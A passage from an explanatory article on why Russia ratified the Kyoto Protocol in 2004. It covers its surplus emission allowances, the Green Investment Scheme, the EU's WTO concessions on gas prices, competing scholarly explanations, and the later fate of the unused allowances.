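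Both documents present the new figure as the correction of an error. Corporate Europe Observatory, a campaign group, called the demand blackmail and complained that Russia never said what the mistake was. The claimed error grew by 8 million tonnes overnight, which looks more like the result of bargaining. The Earth Negotiations Bulletin describes Russia as part of a loose alliance, including Japan, Canada and Australia, that refused the package on the Thursday evening and settled only on Saturday morning. The alliance was also fighting over who could take part in trading and which credits countries could bank.

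By Bernard and colleagues' figures, all the other countries with limits, excluding the United States, together received about 35 million tonnes of carbon a year, hardly more than Russia's 33 million. Russia's increase from 17 million tonnes gave it about 290 million extra allowances over five years, each for one tonne of carbon dioxide. At 5 dollars each, they would be worth almost 1.5 billion dollars.

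But Russia was unlikely to get that much for them, because it already had more allowances than it could sell at a good price. The buyers also had their own forest credits, which reduced what they needed to buy. Countries could not bank forest credits, but Russia could still use its credits first and save ordinary allowances for later.

The American exit made Russia's consent indispensable, so other governments were willing to reopen a settled deal to keep its support. But the exit also removed most of the demand for Russia's surplus allowances, so a concession of still more allowances was worth little. If Russia wanted something valuable in return for ratifying, it had reason to look outside the Protocol.

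### The Green Investment Scheme

Even at a low price, Russia might not find buyers. Every allowance carried an identifier showing which country had issued it, so governments could choose whose allowances to accept, and Grubb expected them to be selective. The EU preferred to cut emissions at home. Japan had a long-running territorial dispute with Russia over the Kuril Islands, and none of the 20 joint climate projects it had announced with Russia in 1998 had gone ahead. Canada badly needed allowances, but its environmental groups objected to paying Russia for "doing nothing". Grubb thought Canada might buy in bulk for as little as one dollar per allowance.

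The Green Investment Scheme was a Russian proposal to overcome this reluctance. Russia would sell allowances and commit to spending the proceeds on environmental projects, such as repairing leaky heating networks or switching power plants from coal to gas. Victor and colleagues had suggested something similar, with the money going into pipelines that would bring Russian gas to Asia to replace coal. At that time Russia and the United States both opposed such earmarking, but by the conference in The Hague in November 2000, the head of the Russian delegation was saying that Russia would consider it. The American exit later made the idea more useful. *Forging alliance with Russia*, an article on the scheme, describes a buyers' market after 2001 in which Russia had to accommodate investors' wishes.

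Russia's energy and economy ministries also supported earmarking, because it would channel money into modernising industry. Grubb pointed out that if buyers demanded the same conditions from Ukraine, earmarking would limit both countries' sales without a formal cartel.

How much the scheme would help the climate depended on the price of allowances, the cost of cutting emissions, and whether Russia sold the allowances that the cuts freed up. Suppose Russia sold an allowance for 5 dollars and spent the money on boilers that saved a tonne of carbon dioxide for every 10 dollars. The buyer would emit one tonne more and Russia half a tonne less, so the scheme would offset only half of the buyer's extra emissions. Russia's cut would also free up half an allowance, and if Russia sold that too, the second buyer's emissions would cancel the cut.

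Buyers disagreed about how strict to be. A 2002 report by Tangen and colleagues, which Grubb summarises, found that the EU would want projects with measurable and verified emission cuts. Japan was also willing to pay for things like training and better statistics, and Canada was in between. The report judged that Russia's institutions had not been adequate even for the earlier pilot projects, and recommended putting a single ministry or commission in charge. *Emissions Trading and Green Investments in Russia* (Moe, Tangen and colleagues, 2003) still judged the concept worthwhile, with potential for real environmental benefits. Russia would find buyers more easily but have less freedom in how it spent their money.

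## What did the European Union concede on Russia's entry to the WTO?

Russia had been trying to join the WTO since 1993, and the European Union was both its largest trading partner and the biggest obstacle to its entry. In May 2004 the EU accepted terms well short of its earlier demands. It stopped insisting that Russia charge its own factories the export price for natural gas, and it let Gazprom, the state-controlled gas company, keep its monopoly on gas exports. President Putin promised the same day to speed up ratification of the Kyoto Protocol.

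### How a country joins the WTO

A country can join the WTO only if every existing member accepts its terms, according to *WTO accession of new Members*, a guide by Australia's foreign ministry. Any member can negotiate separately with the applicant over import tariffs and access for foreign service companies, such as banks. Meanwhile, a working party of interested members checks whether the applicant's laws fit the WTO's rules. The results are combined into a single package, which the working party adopts only if no member objects, according to *WTO Accessions*, a guide by the US trade office.

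In these talks only the applicant has to open its market, so an existing member makes a concession by asking for less.

The EU's consent mattered a lot to Russia because the EU negotiated for 25 countries and accounted for more than half of Russia's trade. Its talks with Moscow had lasted six years and started with 160 points of dispute, according to Business Recorder. But the EU could not guarantee membership, because Russia also needed agreements with the United States, China, Japan and others. In November 2004, six months after the EU agreement, DW's *Russia's WTO Ambitions* (2004) reported that 148 members still had to agree and that the United States wanted stronger action against pirated music and films.

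### The dispute over cheap gas

By the spring of 2004, most of the remaining disagreement was about gas. Russian industry paid about $27–28 for 1,000 cubic metres, while Western Europe paid $110 for Russian gas, according to AFP's *EU offers backing for Russian WTO entry, gets Kyoto pledge* (2004). The EU regarded the low domestic price as an unfair advantage for Russian manufacturers. It also wanted Russia to open its gas pipelines to other companies and end Gazprom's export monopoly, which together would have let Gazprom's rivals sell Russian gas directly to Europe.

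Russia replied that cheap energy was a natural advantage of a country with so much gas, and that the EU's demands went beyond the WTO's rules. Putin called the demands "unfounded and rigid", according to The Moscow Times' *Illarionov Makes His Case On Kyoto*.

The economist Åslund (2004), in *Kyoto could be Russia's ticket to Europe*, thought Russia had the better argument. He wrote that gas has no single world price because it is so expensive to transport, and that the EU had not deregulated its own gas market either. Norway has cheap electricity because it has plenty of hydropower, and he saw Russia's cheap gas the same way. But he accepted that the domestic price should cover the full cost of supply, and suggested that Russia commit to raising it by about 20% a year for five or six years.

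Åslund also proposed that Russia ratify the Kyoto Protocol in return for the EU's consent to its WTO entry. He argued that ratifying would cost Russia nothing, and that Russia needed to offer something for what would be a substantial EU concession. Six weeks after his article appeared, the two sides did something very similar at a summit.

### From Johannesburg to the "package"

Prime Minister Kasyanov spoke of both early ratification and the WTO in a speech in Johannesburg in September 2002. According to the summary in the United Nations' *China Announces Kyoto Protocol Ratification*, he described Russia's preparations to join the WTO as good for trade with developing countries and did not make membership a condition for ratifying. A deputy economy minister, Mukhamed Tsikanov, was more guarded at the same summit. Douma and Ratsiborinskaya quote him as saying that Russia might not ratify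 because it lacked an "economic interest" in the treaty.

Russia had still not ratified the protocol by March 2003, when the EU's environment commissioner, Margot Wallström, went to Moscow with the Greek and Italian environment ministers to press for ratification. In May the environmental group WWF accused German Gref, Russia's minister for economic development and trade, of holding up the bill, according to AFP's *WWF blames Russian minister for blocking Kyoto Protocol* (2003). Gref also led Russia's WTO talks with the EU.

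That summer the economy minister suggested that Putin withhold ratification of the Kyoto Protocol until Russia had a guarantee of WTO membership, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Russia Will Not Sign the Kyoto Treaty*. The minister was also negotiating the WTO terms, so the suggestion is strong evidence that part of the government wanted to exchange ratification for membership.

Other people in Moscow argued publicly for an exchange. Vyacheslav Nikonov, director of the political research group Politika, said that if the EU demanded ratification, "it should give us something in return". SWP (2003), a paper from a German foreign policy institute, records that he mentioned WTO entry, an end to visa requirements, and Kaliningrad, a detached piece of Russia between Poland and Lithuania, which were both about to join the EU.

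The organisers of the Moscow climate conference in September 2003 had intended it as the first meeting of the Protocol's parties, but the Protocol could not take effect until Russia ratified it. Putin told the delegates that Russia would decide "in accordance with the national interests". He also joked that a warmer Russia would spend less on fur coats. The head of the UN climate secretariat, Joke Waller-Hunter, said openly that she had hoped for a ratification date.

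The signals became more confusing in December:

- **2 December:** Illarionov, Putin's economic adviser, told reporters that Russia could not ratify the Protocol in its current form. In the same remarks he attacked the EU's demand for higher gas prices.
- **3 December:** Tsikanov contradicted him and said that Russia was "moving towards ratification", according to Greenpeace.
- **4 December:** An unnamed Kremlin official said that Russia intended to ratify but wanted changes to the treaty first, as AFP's *Russia demands changes to Kyoto pact* (2003) reported.

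Danilov-Danilian, the former environment agency head, told the Los Angeles Times that bargaining was the most likely explanation for Illarionov's statement. He thought this was a clumsy way to bargain, and that Russia would do better to announce that it intended to ratify, then negotiate openly over what it would get in return.

On 28 January 2004 Günter Verheugen, the EU commissioner for enlargement, told the German parliament's Europe committee that there were signs that Russia was trying to link ratification of the Kyoto Protocol to its WTO entry. According to the minutes published by the Bundestag (2004), he said that Russia saw this less as a formal condition than as a political package, in which it would ratify the Protocol and face lower requirements for WTO entry. DW's *Fresh Bid to Secure Russian Signature to Kyoto* (2004) quotes him as saying that he understood the Russian approach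 as "an attempt to get us to relax some of our demands".

Verheugen did not run the trade talks, and he spoke of signs rather than an offer. But he correctly predicted that both questions would move forward in the first half of 2004.

In February, the campaign group Friends of the Earth asked the EU trade commissioner, Pascal Lamy, to call for a freeze on the WTO talks until Russia ratified the Kyoto Protocol, Agence Europe (2004) reported. The talks went ahead. By mid-May the Commission was publicly asking only for a gas price that covered production costs and a minimum profit, so it had moved away from the export price before the leaders met.

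### The terms of 21 May 2004

Lamy and Gref signed the agreement in Moscow on 21 May, at a Russia-EU summit. The Dutch site parlement.com reproduced the terms in *Afspraak met EU brengt Rusland dichter bij lidmaatschap WHO* (2004) ("Agreement with EU brings Russia closer to WTO membership"). Russia agreed to cap its average import tariffs at 7.6% for industrial goods, 11% for fish and 13% for farm products. It also accepted import quotas for meat and poultry worth about 600 million euros a year, or 15% of the EU's farm exports to Russia.

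The following compares the EU's demands with the result on the more contested subjects. Digges (2004), who reported on the summit for the environmental group Bellona, is the main source for the demands, and The Economist (2004) is the source for the delays in telecommunications.

| Subject | What the EU had wanted | What it accepted |
|---|---|---|
| Gas price for Russian industry, per 1,000 cubic metres | The export price, over $100 | $37–42 by 2006 and $49–57 by 2010 |
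| Gazprom's export monopoly | An end to it | No change |
| Pipelines | Access for foreign companies | Russia offered access to independent companies |
| Banking and insurance | An open market | Some commitments, but no general right to open branches |
| Telecommunications | An open market | Russia had until 2007 to open it |
| Charges for flying over Siberia | Fair charges for EU airlines | Charges based on cost by 2013 at the latest |

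The EU's largest concession was on the gas price. Russia promised to roughly double its domestic price over six years, a rise of 10 to 13% a year. That would bring it to about half of what Western Europe paid in 2004. The EU accepted a smaller rise than Åslund, a critic of its position, had suggested as a compromise. His 20% a year would have brought the price to $68 after five years and $82 after six.

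Russia had also already planned the increase. The Commission described the new prices as in line with Russia's energy strategy, which the Russian government had confirmed in August 2003, nine months before the summit. Alexei Moiseyev, an economist at the Moscow investment bank Renaissance Capital, told Digges that "the things they gave up they were planning to give up anyway". This is a fair description of the gas terms, but less so of the whole agreement, since Russia also accepted limits on tariffs and commitments in many service industries.

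Lamy acknowledged that the EU had not got what it wanted. Agence Europe's *Lamy regrets Russia's refusal to open up its banking and insurance market* (2004) reports that he regretted in particular that European banks and insurers still could not open branches freely in Russia. The Commission's president, Romano Prodi, called the agreement a compromise. The Economist called it "a big win for Russia" and said it was unclear what the EU had got in return.

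The EU gave up fairly little. It did not have to lower any of its own tariffs. Under a partnership agreement in force since 1997, Russian goods already faced the same EU tariffs as goods from most other countries, and quotas applied only to some steel products. If Åslund was right about the WTO's rules, the EU might never have won its main demand anyway. Most of the loss fell on European manufacturers that competed with Russian users of cheap gas.

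The concession on gas prices also slightly harmed the climate. The Commission pointed out that higher prices would encourage Russians to waste less energy, which would support the aims of the Kyoto Protocol. By the same reasoning, the EU weakened an incentive to cut emissions when it accepted a slower increase, in a country whose Kyoto limit required no cuts.

### The evidence of a bargain, and the denials

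Russian officials openly linked ratification to WTO entry in the week of the summit. Sergei Yastrzhembsky, Russia's envoy to the EU, said that ratification would depend on whether Russia saw its interests "welcomed and satisfied in different spheres", and gave the WTO as an example. Henry and Sundstrom take the remark from a newspaper report published the day before the agreement. At the press conference after the signing, Putin said that the EU had "met us halfway" on the WTO and that this was bound to improve Russia's attitude to ratification.

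Putin also said the two issues were not linked, according to the Lawrence Journal-World's *EU backs Russia's WTO bid*. He gave no date, mentioned continuing concerns about Russia's obligations, and said he could not guarantee the result because parliament would decide. That last caution meant little because his supporters held two thirds of the seats in the Duma.

Alexander Golub, an economist at Environmental Defense, the American group that had disputed Illarionov's forecasts, gave the most specific account of an exchange. He told Henry and Sundstrom in 2005 that his organisation had acted as a go-between and had suggested to the European Commission that Russia might ratify if the EU withdrew its demand that Russia raise domestic gas prices to world levels.

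Golub's organisation had campaigned for ratification, so it had a reason to emphasise its own role, and Henry and Sundstrom cite no one at the Commission who confirms the story. But the story closely fits the outcome, since the EU withdrew that demand and Russia ratified the protocol.

EU officials, by contrast, told The Economist that the Russians had never raised Kyoto as a bargaining chip. Some months earlier, a senior Commission official had told The Moscow Times that Russia had made no official proposal. The official did suspect a link, having noticed that Kasyanov would mention Kyoto in one sentence and the WTO in the next. Illarionov denied any connection.

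These denials are compatible with an informal exchange. If a private organisation carried the suggestion, officials on both sides could truthfully say that the other had never asked. Both sides also had reasons to avoid a written bargain. The EU would have had to explain to its industries why it was making trade concessions in return for Russia's ratification, and Russia would have lost the freedom to keep delaying it.

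The public record therefore supports an informal understanding much better than a formal bargain. It doesn't show that the understanding was the main reason Russia ratified, because Russia may have intended to ratify anyway and used the delay to get better WTO terms.

### Ratification within months, membership after eight years

Once Putin had decided, the treaty passed through the government and parliament in a few weeks, after waiting for more than five years, according to RFE/RL's *Trading Hot Air For WTO Support*. The cabinet approved ratification on 30 September 2004 and sent the bill to the Duma on 7 October. The Duma voted for it on 22 October by 334 to 73, with two abstentions. Five days later the upper house, the Federation Council, approved it by 139 votes to 1. Putin signed the law on 4 November.

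*Kyoto als Eintrittskarte in die WTO?* ("Kyoto as an admission ticket to the WTO?"), a German article from 2004, reports that supporters of ratification relied mainly on arguments about foreign policy and WTO entry, while opponents warned of damage to the economy.

The EU made its concession five months before the Duma voted, in return for only Putin's word. It kept some leverage because the working party had to approve Russia's final package without objection, and the EU was a member. If Russia had broken its promise on Kyoto, it would have had to ask for the EU's consent again.

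Russia did not join the WTO until 22 August 2012, nearly eight years after it ratified the Protocol. In May 2004, Lamy had thought it unlikely to join before 2006, according to Agence Europe's *Satisfaction after agreement on WTO accession, although unlikely before 2006* (2004).

Much of the delay was unrelated to the EU. Russia had to reach agreements with the United States and other members and rewrite many of its laws. Georgia, which had fought a war with Russia in 2008, withheld its consent until the two countries agreed in November 2011 on how to monitor trade across their disputed borders.

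But the EU agreement also needed further work. In November 2010 the EU and Russia announced for a second time that they had concluded their bilateral talks, after settling a dispute over Russia's export duties on rough timber, according to Agence Europe's *Path to WTO accession open* (2010). They also resolved a disagreement over rail charges, as Greens/EFA's *WTO + Freihandel = Demokratie?* (2010) notes. The Moscow Times (2010) reported that Russia still had to negotiate with the EU and other members over its rules for foreign investment and its health checks on imported food.

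The long wait for entry made Russia's promise on gas prices weaker than it had looked in 2004. Russia's WTO commitments would bind it only once it joined, in 2012, and the last date in the price schedule was 2010. Under the entry terms described by The Moscow Times (2011), Russia could keep regulating gas prices for households but had to introduce market prices for industry gradually.

Russia had the full benefit of WTO membership in its trade with the EU for less than ten years. In March 2022, after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, the EU and several other WTO members announced that they would stop giving it most-favored-nation treatment, the basic WTO rule that a member must not charge one member's goods higher tariffs than another's. The EU at first relied mainly on bans on particular imports and exports rather than raising tariffs on all Russian goods. It added high tariffs on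 Russian grain in July 2024 and began to raise tariffs on Russian fertiliser in July 2025.

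## Was it the allowances, the WTO agreement or Russia's standing abroad that decided ratification?

The surplus meant that ratifying would cost Russia almost nothing, which removed the best reason for refusing. But President Putin still waited more than two years after announcing that Russia would move ahead. Nothing in those years restored the value that the allowances had lost when the United States refused to join, but in May 2004 the European Union changed its position on Russian gas prices. The evidence suggests that Russia ratified when it did because of its relations with Europe, and above all because of the WTO terms.

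### Four explanations

Researchers and people who took part in the debate have offered four explanations, and more than one of them can be true. They lead to different expectations about what Russia should have done and said:

| Main cause | When Russia should have ratified | What officials should have talked about | What Russia should have done afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Revenue from allowances | Early, with less enthusiasm after the American exit | Sales and foreign investment | Hurried to set up the systems it needed in order to sell |
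| The EU's WTO concession | Soon after the concession | Kyoto and the WTO together | Lost interest in the Protocol itself |
| Standing abroad | Early, or when its reputation needed help | Responsibility and leadership | Stayed in as long as this was cheap |
| Delay to raise the price | Only after a good offer | Contradictory positions, without a date | Dropped its objections |

Deliberate delay explains only the date. A government that holds out for a better price must already be willing to sell.

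### The argument over growth

The most prominent argument in Moscow was over whether the limit would hold back the economy. Illarionov's institute had estimated that the economy could grow by at most 1.25% a year without exceeding the limit, while Environmental Defense expected emissions to reach only 86% of the limit even if output doubled.

Illarionov also thought the treaty unfair, because China had no limit and the United States had rejected its limit. He told The Moscow Times that the idea of Russia earning money from allowances was "a myth". He suggested that the largest emitters should join or that the Protocol should not require any reductions, though it already required none from Russia.

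He turned out to be wrong. In 2010, the middle year of the first commitment period, Russia emitted 2,202 million tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2012). *Climate policy according to Gazprom*, published by openDemocracy, gives the drop from the 1990 level as 34.2%, so Russia was using about 66% of its limit, less than even Environmental Defense had guessed.

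The comparison is a little unfair to Illarionov, since Russia's output did not double, partly because of the 2009 recession. But his formula, that each 1% of growth adds 2% to carbon dioxide emissions, had failed well before then. In 2006 the economy grew by 6.7%, which by his formula should have raised emissions by more than 13%, but they rose by 2.6% (Korppoo 2008, *Russia and the post-2012 climate regime*).

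Growth had averaged 6–7% a year since 2000, about five times his supposed ceiling. The inventories available to the Kremlin in 2004 showed that emissions were still far below the 1990 level.

Some people took him seriously for reasons other than bargaining, though. Ksenia Yudayeva, an economist at the Carnegie Moscow Center, found some of his arguments quite convincing and thought emissions might return to the 1990 level by 2008.

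### Scientists, companies and ministries

Yuri Izrael, the head of a climate institute at the Russian Academy of Sciences, made the scientific case against the treaty. He doubted that people had much to do with climate change, though he did not deny that it was happening, as Poberezhskaya and Martus explain in *Climate Obstruction in Russia* (2024). He led an Academy report to Putin which said that the Protocol "lacks scientific validity and would not be effective", and he asked Putin to revoke Russia's signature.

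Other opponents went further. In a commentary for the environmental group Bellona, Pasko (2004) describes an Academy seminar where a professor said that more carbon dioxide could only cool the lower atmosphere.

Most Russian climate scientists disagreed with Izrael, and more than 250 members of the Academy signed a petition for ratification in 2003. His argument that the Protocol would be ineffective was stronger than his doubts about the science, since it limited neither American nor Chinese emissions. But that was a weak reason for Russia to stay out, because the treaty did not require it to cut emissions.

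Putin does not seem to have acted on the Academy's advice. On 18 May 2004 the newspaper Izvestiya quoted the Academy's conclusion that the Protocol did not meet Russia's interests, but three days later Putin promised to speed up ratification. The domestic quarrel over climate science eased after 2004, and the official line moved closer to the international consensus, according to *International Science, Domestic Politics* (2012). This suggests that the scientific doubts had depended partly on the political question.

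Russian industry was divided over ratification. Henry and Sundstrom name the mining company Norilsk Nickel and the oil company Yukos among the opponents. Norilsk reportedly feared stricter environmental standards in the Arctic, and oil companies feared weaker demand. Supporters included Gazprom, Russian Aluminium, the main association of Russian industrialists and the electricity company RAO UES, which produced about a third of the country's carbon dioxide emissions. Members of the National Carbon Union, a business group that lobbied for ratification, produced more than a third of Russia's greenhouse gas emissions.

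In the United States, Canada and Australia, by contrast, energy companies generally opposed the Protocol. The surplus probably explains much of the difference. Russian power companies had little reason to expect an order to cut emissions, and foreign partners might pay for new equipment through Joint Implementation.

The ministries fought partly over who would be in charge. The economy ministry became less keen on ratification in 2002, when it realised that the energy ministry might get control of the project mechanisms. Poberezhskaya and Martus count the energy ministry among the opponents, while Henry and Sundstrom think it supported ratification most of the time. A former energy ministry official told Henry and Sundstrom that opinion there had turned against the treaty just before Putin decided, which may explain the disagreement.

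Ordinary Russians hardly took part in the debate over ratification. In a 2003 survey for Greenpeace, 81% of the 1,000 people questioned had never heard of the Kyoto Protocol, although the sample over-represented remote towns.

### The president's freedom to decide

The political scientists Henry and Sundstrom studied why Russia took so long to accept a treaty that seemed to favour it. They interviewed fourteen people in Moscow and Washington, including ministry officials, a Duma deputy, economists and environmental campaigners, and compared their accounts with official statements and press reports.

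They found that the domestic camps were fairly evenly matched and that none of them could force Putin to decide their way. His party dominated the Duma, the upper house had become loyal to him, and the constitution barred him from running for a third term, so he did not have to fear the voters. He could delay, contradict himself and then decide on foreign-policy grounds. Once he announced his decision, almost all the ministries supported it, and by 2005 few ministry spokespeople would admit that their ministry had ever wavered.

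Henry and Sundstrom conclude that Russia's image and its gains in other foreign negotiations mattered more to Putin than revenue from the Protocol. Several of their interviewees stressed his wish to stand with Europe. Alexander Kosarikov, deputy chairman of the Duma's ecology committee, said the main reason was Putin's desire "not to move away from a common European politics".

European leaders repeatedly raised ratification with Putin. Jacques Chirac, the French president, urged him to ratify in September 2003, and WWF's Russian branch worked through WWF's European offices to get Chirac and the German chancellor, Gerhard Schröder, to press him. But Henry and Sundstrom point out that Putin would have ratified much earlier if Russia's image had been the main concern. They think the WTO concession was the deciding factor.

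Their account is stronger on how Russia decided to ratify than on why. None of the interviewees they quote worked in Putin's own administration, and many had campaigned for ratification. Aleksei Kokorin of WWF, for example, told them that his side could never have succeeded without WWF International. He may be right, but campaigners are likely to overrate pressure they helped to organise.

Buchner and Dall'Olio (2004), in *Russia: The Long Road to Ratification*, give more weight to domestic groups, which they say other researchers had often overlooked. They also confirm that the president's role was key, so their disagreement with other accounts is smaller than it looks. Domestic opponents can explain part of the delay without explaining why Putin eventually agreed to ratify. Poberezhskaya and Martus, for instance, report a belief that Illarionov delayed ratification by two years.

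*A great ecological power in global climate policy?* (Tynkkynen, 2010) examines how five Moscow dailies framed global climate policy in the 394 articles they printed on it between 2000 and 2004. Some presented it as a mission that would raise Russia's prestige, some as a deal to accept only if it served the national interest, and some as a duty. All of them assumed that Russia was a great power. The share of articles that discussed relations with the EU rose from 7% in 2000–2002 to 32% in 2004.

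Her articles also show that the surplus and Russia's image were connected. In 2002 the government newspaper Rossiiskaya Gazeta boasted that Russia had cut its greenhouse gas emissions by a third in ten years, although the cut came from the collapse of Soviet industry rather than from environmental policy. The fall in emissions that gave Russia allowances to sell also let it present itself as a model country.

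Newspapers are weak evidence of Putin's motives, especially when, as Tynkkynen notes, Russian journalists commonly censored themselves. She accepts that Russia ratified in exchange for the EU's support for its WTO entry, and that concern for its image was also a main factor.

### The case for the Protocol's own benefits

Other researchers put more weight on what Russia could gain from the treaty itself. Andonova (2008) writes that Russia at first opposed numerical limits under the 1992 convention, and that Kyoto then gave it "a significant economic stake" by letting it return to its 1990 emissions or sell the allowances it didn't use. This is probably the best argument that the allowances mattered, but it explains why Russia accepted a limit in 1997 better than why it ratified in 2004. Andonova also writes that Putin wavered for years despite these favourable conditions.

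Revenue did affect Russia's attitude. After the United States withdrew, the deputy economy minister Mukhamed Tsikanov said that Russia "is losing economic reasons to ratify" (quoted in Buchner and Dall'Olio). *Why did Russia ratify the Kyoto protocol?* (Tipton 2008) describes economic motives at the start and a wider mix of pressures later.

Russia's slow preparation for trading, however, suggests that the hope of revenue was no longer its main motive in 2004. It needed a full emissions inventory and a registry of allowances, but it didn't submit its first full inventory until early 2007, later than any other Annex I country. Its action plan promised rules for Joint Implementation by mid-2005, but the government adopted them in May 2007, according to Douma and Ratsiborinskaya. Disorganisation may explain some of the delay, but a government that had ratified for the money would have had a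 strong reason to overcome it.

The energy researcher Morena Skalamera makes the boldest case for material benefits. She argues in openDemocracy that direct economic gains, especially Gazprom's, mattered far more than the WTO. Gazprom hoped that foreign partners would pay to repair its pipelines, that it would profit from carbon trading, and that European factories would switch from coal to gas. By her account, it was the most insistent lobbyist for ratification by mid-2004. It also had access to Putin, because its chairman, Dmitry Medvedev, was his chief of staff.

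Unlike the accounts that rest on the size of the surplus, this one includes something that changed shortly before the decision. But Skalamera shows that Gazprom had a motive and an opportunity, not that its lobbying changed Putin's mind. Two of her other arguments are weak:

- She calls the extra forest credits the decisive concession, but Russia got them in November 2001 and then waited three years.
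- She writes that Russia benefited by about $10 billion a year. Tynkkynen gives the same figure as an estimate from 2002 of what Russia could gain, including foreign investment. By 2004, the estimate for emissions trading was at most $2 billion a year.

The WTO agreement also suited Gazprom because it left the company's monopoly on gas exports intact. Gazprom could favour ratification as part of that package without caring much about spare allowances. Most of the gains Skalamera lists would not have come from selling allowances.

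### What moved Putin in 2004

Russia already had its surplus allowances and forest credits when Putin announced in April 2002 that it would soon move ahead with ratification. Two years later it still had both and had not ratified, so they can't explain why he moved in 2004. The EU's retreat over gas prices in May 2004 can explain the timing, and Putin said then that it would improve Russia's attitude to ratification.

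Events in the months before that were consistent with a deliberate delay. An EU official told The Moscow Times that the Russians knew they would benefit but were "playing poker". According to the New Statesman, Putin dissociated himself from the views of his adviser Illarionov at a meeting with Romano Prodi, the president of the European Commission. After Illarionov announced in December 2003 that Russia would not ratify the treaty in its current form, the Competitive Enterprise Institute, an American group that opposed the treaty, published an article called *Russia Isn't Bluffing on Kyoto*, but Russia ratified it less than a year later.

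Douma and Ratsiborinskaya think Russia's very negative stance was in all likelihood a strategy to win WTO concessions. That seems right about Putin, who could have silenced critics such as Illarionov but had reasons to let him speak. It seems less true of Illarionov himself, who appears to have believed what he said. In July 2004, after the EU had made its concession, he told a conference on the treaty at the Academy of Sciences that Britain was using "bribes, blackmail and murder threats" to force ratification, as The Moscow Times reported in *Illarionov Attacks Britain, Vows to Bury Kyoto*. He went on attacking the Protocol after Russia had ratified it.

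Kokorin and Korppoo offer more innocent explanations for the delay. Kokorin said that Putin "simply acted very slowly" because he wanted to be sure that the opponents were wrong. Korppoo adds that Russian experts wanted the decision to look rational and well informed, since contradictory official statements had damaged the country's credibility after the Soviet collapse. But the delay brought two more years of contradictory statements, which fits poorly with that aim.

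The WTO agreement does not fully explain the date either, because four months passed between the summit in May and the cabinet's approval on 30 September. Pasko reports that Russian observers linked the approval to Beslan, where militants had seized a school at the beginning of September. Putin responded to the siege with plans that the West saw as a further restriction of democracy, and ratification gave European governments some good news. This may be why he acted in September rather than later, but the only evidence is the timing, and he had already promised in May to speed up ratification.

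Once the bill reached the Duma, Putin hurried it through. One committee chairman had said the Duma could not finish before the end of the year, and another expected it to take until spring 2005, according to RFE/RL. On 12 October Putin said publicly that he hoped parliament would discuss the bill favourably. The committees then held perfunctory hearings, and the Duma voted on 22 October, in time for the EU summit planned for 11 November. Most analysts at the time linked the haste to the WTO. The EU had already signed its WTO agreement with Russia in May, so Putin was probably keeping his side of the understanding rather than trying to win new terms.

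Officials disagreed about why Russia ratified, so their explanations are of limited help. Gref, the economy minister, said shortly before ratification that the Kremlin saw it mainly as a symbolic gesture to improve Russia's image. But he had negotiated the WTO terms himself, so he was hardly neutral.

Alexander Bedritsky, Russia's chief negotiator on the Protocol, called the decision pragmatic. He said that if Russia refused, the other countries would lower the threshold for the Protocol to take effect and go ahead without it. The Protocol's rules did not allow that, but the others could have negotiated a new treaty, and Russia would then have lost its bargaining power and its surplus allowances.

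### Did the surplus "buy" ratification?

Russia's limit was well above its emissions, so it had no cuts to make, and ratifying would require little beyond better statistics and some administration. That made refusal hard to justify, but it gave Putin no pressing reason to act. To be worthwhile, ratification had to bring Russia something it could not get by staying out. The allowances had once been expected to bring in a great deal of money, but by 2004 expectations had fallen. Izrael, an opponent of ratification, thought Russia would get no more than 300–400 million euros. The WTO terms and the goodwill of European leaders gave Putin further reasons to ratify.

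The same WTO terms might not have been enough if Russia's limit had constrained its emissions, but in the middle scenario such a limit would have had to be below 73% of 1990 emissions. Negotiators could therefore have given Russia considerably fewer allowances and still kept ratification almost free. The extra allowances were useful mainly in case Russia had the kind of growth that Illarionov predicted.

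Russia would probably have refused to ratify if its limit had been, say, 65% of its 1990 emissions. Illarionov's claim that the actual limit would restrict growth was false, but it helped to delay ratification for about two years. If the claim had been true, it would have been much more persuasive, and the power companies that supported the treaty would have had good reason to change sides.

Vladimir Kotov, a Russian economist whom Henry and Sundstrom quote, offers the best argument on the other side. He thought the economic benefits of WTO entry were several times larger than Russia's potential losses from overshooting its Kyoto limit. But ratification only got Russia easier terms from one very important member, which were worth less than membership itself. Those terms might have outweighed the losses from a slightly binding limit, but probably not those from a strict one.

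Russia's later behaviour supports this. In 2008 it was still outside the WTO and still wanted recognition as a great power, but governments now expected it to accept real cuts. In a submission that September, described by Korppoo, Russia called a collective cut of 25–40% by 2020 "unreasonable" and asked for commitments that countries could adjust along the way. In 2011 its chief climate negotiator, Oleg Shamanov, said Russia would "never" join a second Kyoto period because the agreement would not cover every country (The Moscow Times, 2011).

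That objection was just as true in 2004, when Putin ratified anyway. The comparison is imperfect, because nobody offered Russia a trade concession for these later commitments. *Continuity and change in Russia's climate negotiations position and strategy* (Andonova and Alexieva, 2012) also concludes that unconstrained economic growth remained Russia's primary concern, even as it tried to look like a responsible power.

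It is harder to say what Putin would have done with the surplus but without the WTO terms. From 2002 until May 2004 he could have ratified with the surplus alone and did not, so it was not enough while he could hope for more. But this doesn't prove that he needed more. If the EU had convinced him that it would never offer anything, he would have had to choose between ratifying for a modest income and Europe's thanks, and getting nothing but the blame for killing the treaty. He could not have put off that choice for long, because the first commitment period was due to start in 2008. More likely than not, he would still have ratified, though later and perhaps for a smaller favour.

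## What happened to the surplus after Russia ratified?

Most of the surplus stayed in Russia's registry unused. From 2008 to 2012, Russia emitted about two thirds of what the Protocol allowed, leaving a surplus of 5.4 billion allowances. It converted about 5% of them into project credits, apparently sold none directly, and lost any use for the rest when it refused a second set of limits.

### Where the allowances went

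According to UNFCCC's *Final compilation and accounting report for the Russian Federation* (2016), Russia received 16.62 billion allowances, five times its 1990 emissions, and emitted 11.19 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide equivalent. The gap was wider than the middle scenario of 2001 implied, even with all the greenhouse gases included. Russia covered all of these emissions with its own allowances. In its *Report upon expiration of the additional period for fulfilling commitments* (2015), Russia asked to carry nothing over to a later period. At the end of 2017, Russia's registry still held 5.14 billion unused allowances.

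| Russia's allowances by the end of 2017 | Million (rounded) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Covered Russia's own emissions | 11,188 | 67.3% |
| Left the registry's accounts, nearly all as project credits | 261 | 1.6% |
| Cancelled to cover net emissions from forests and land use | 27 | 0.2% |
| Still unused | 5,142 | 30.9% |
| Total | 16,617 | 100% |

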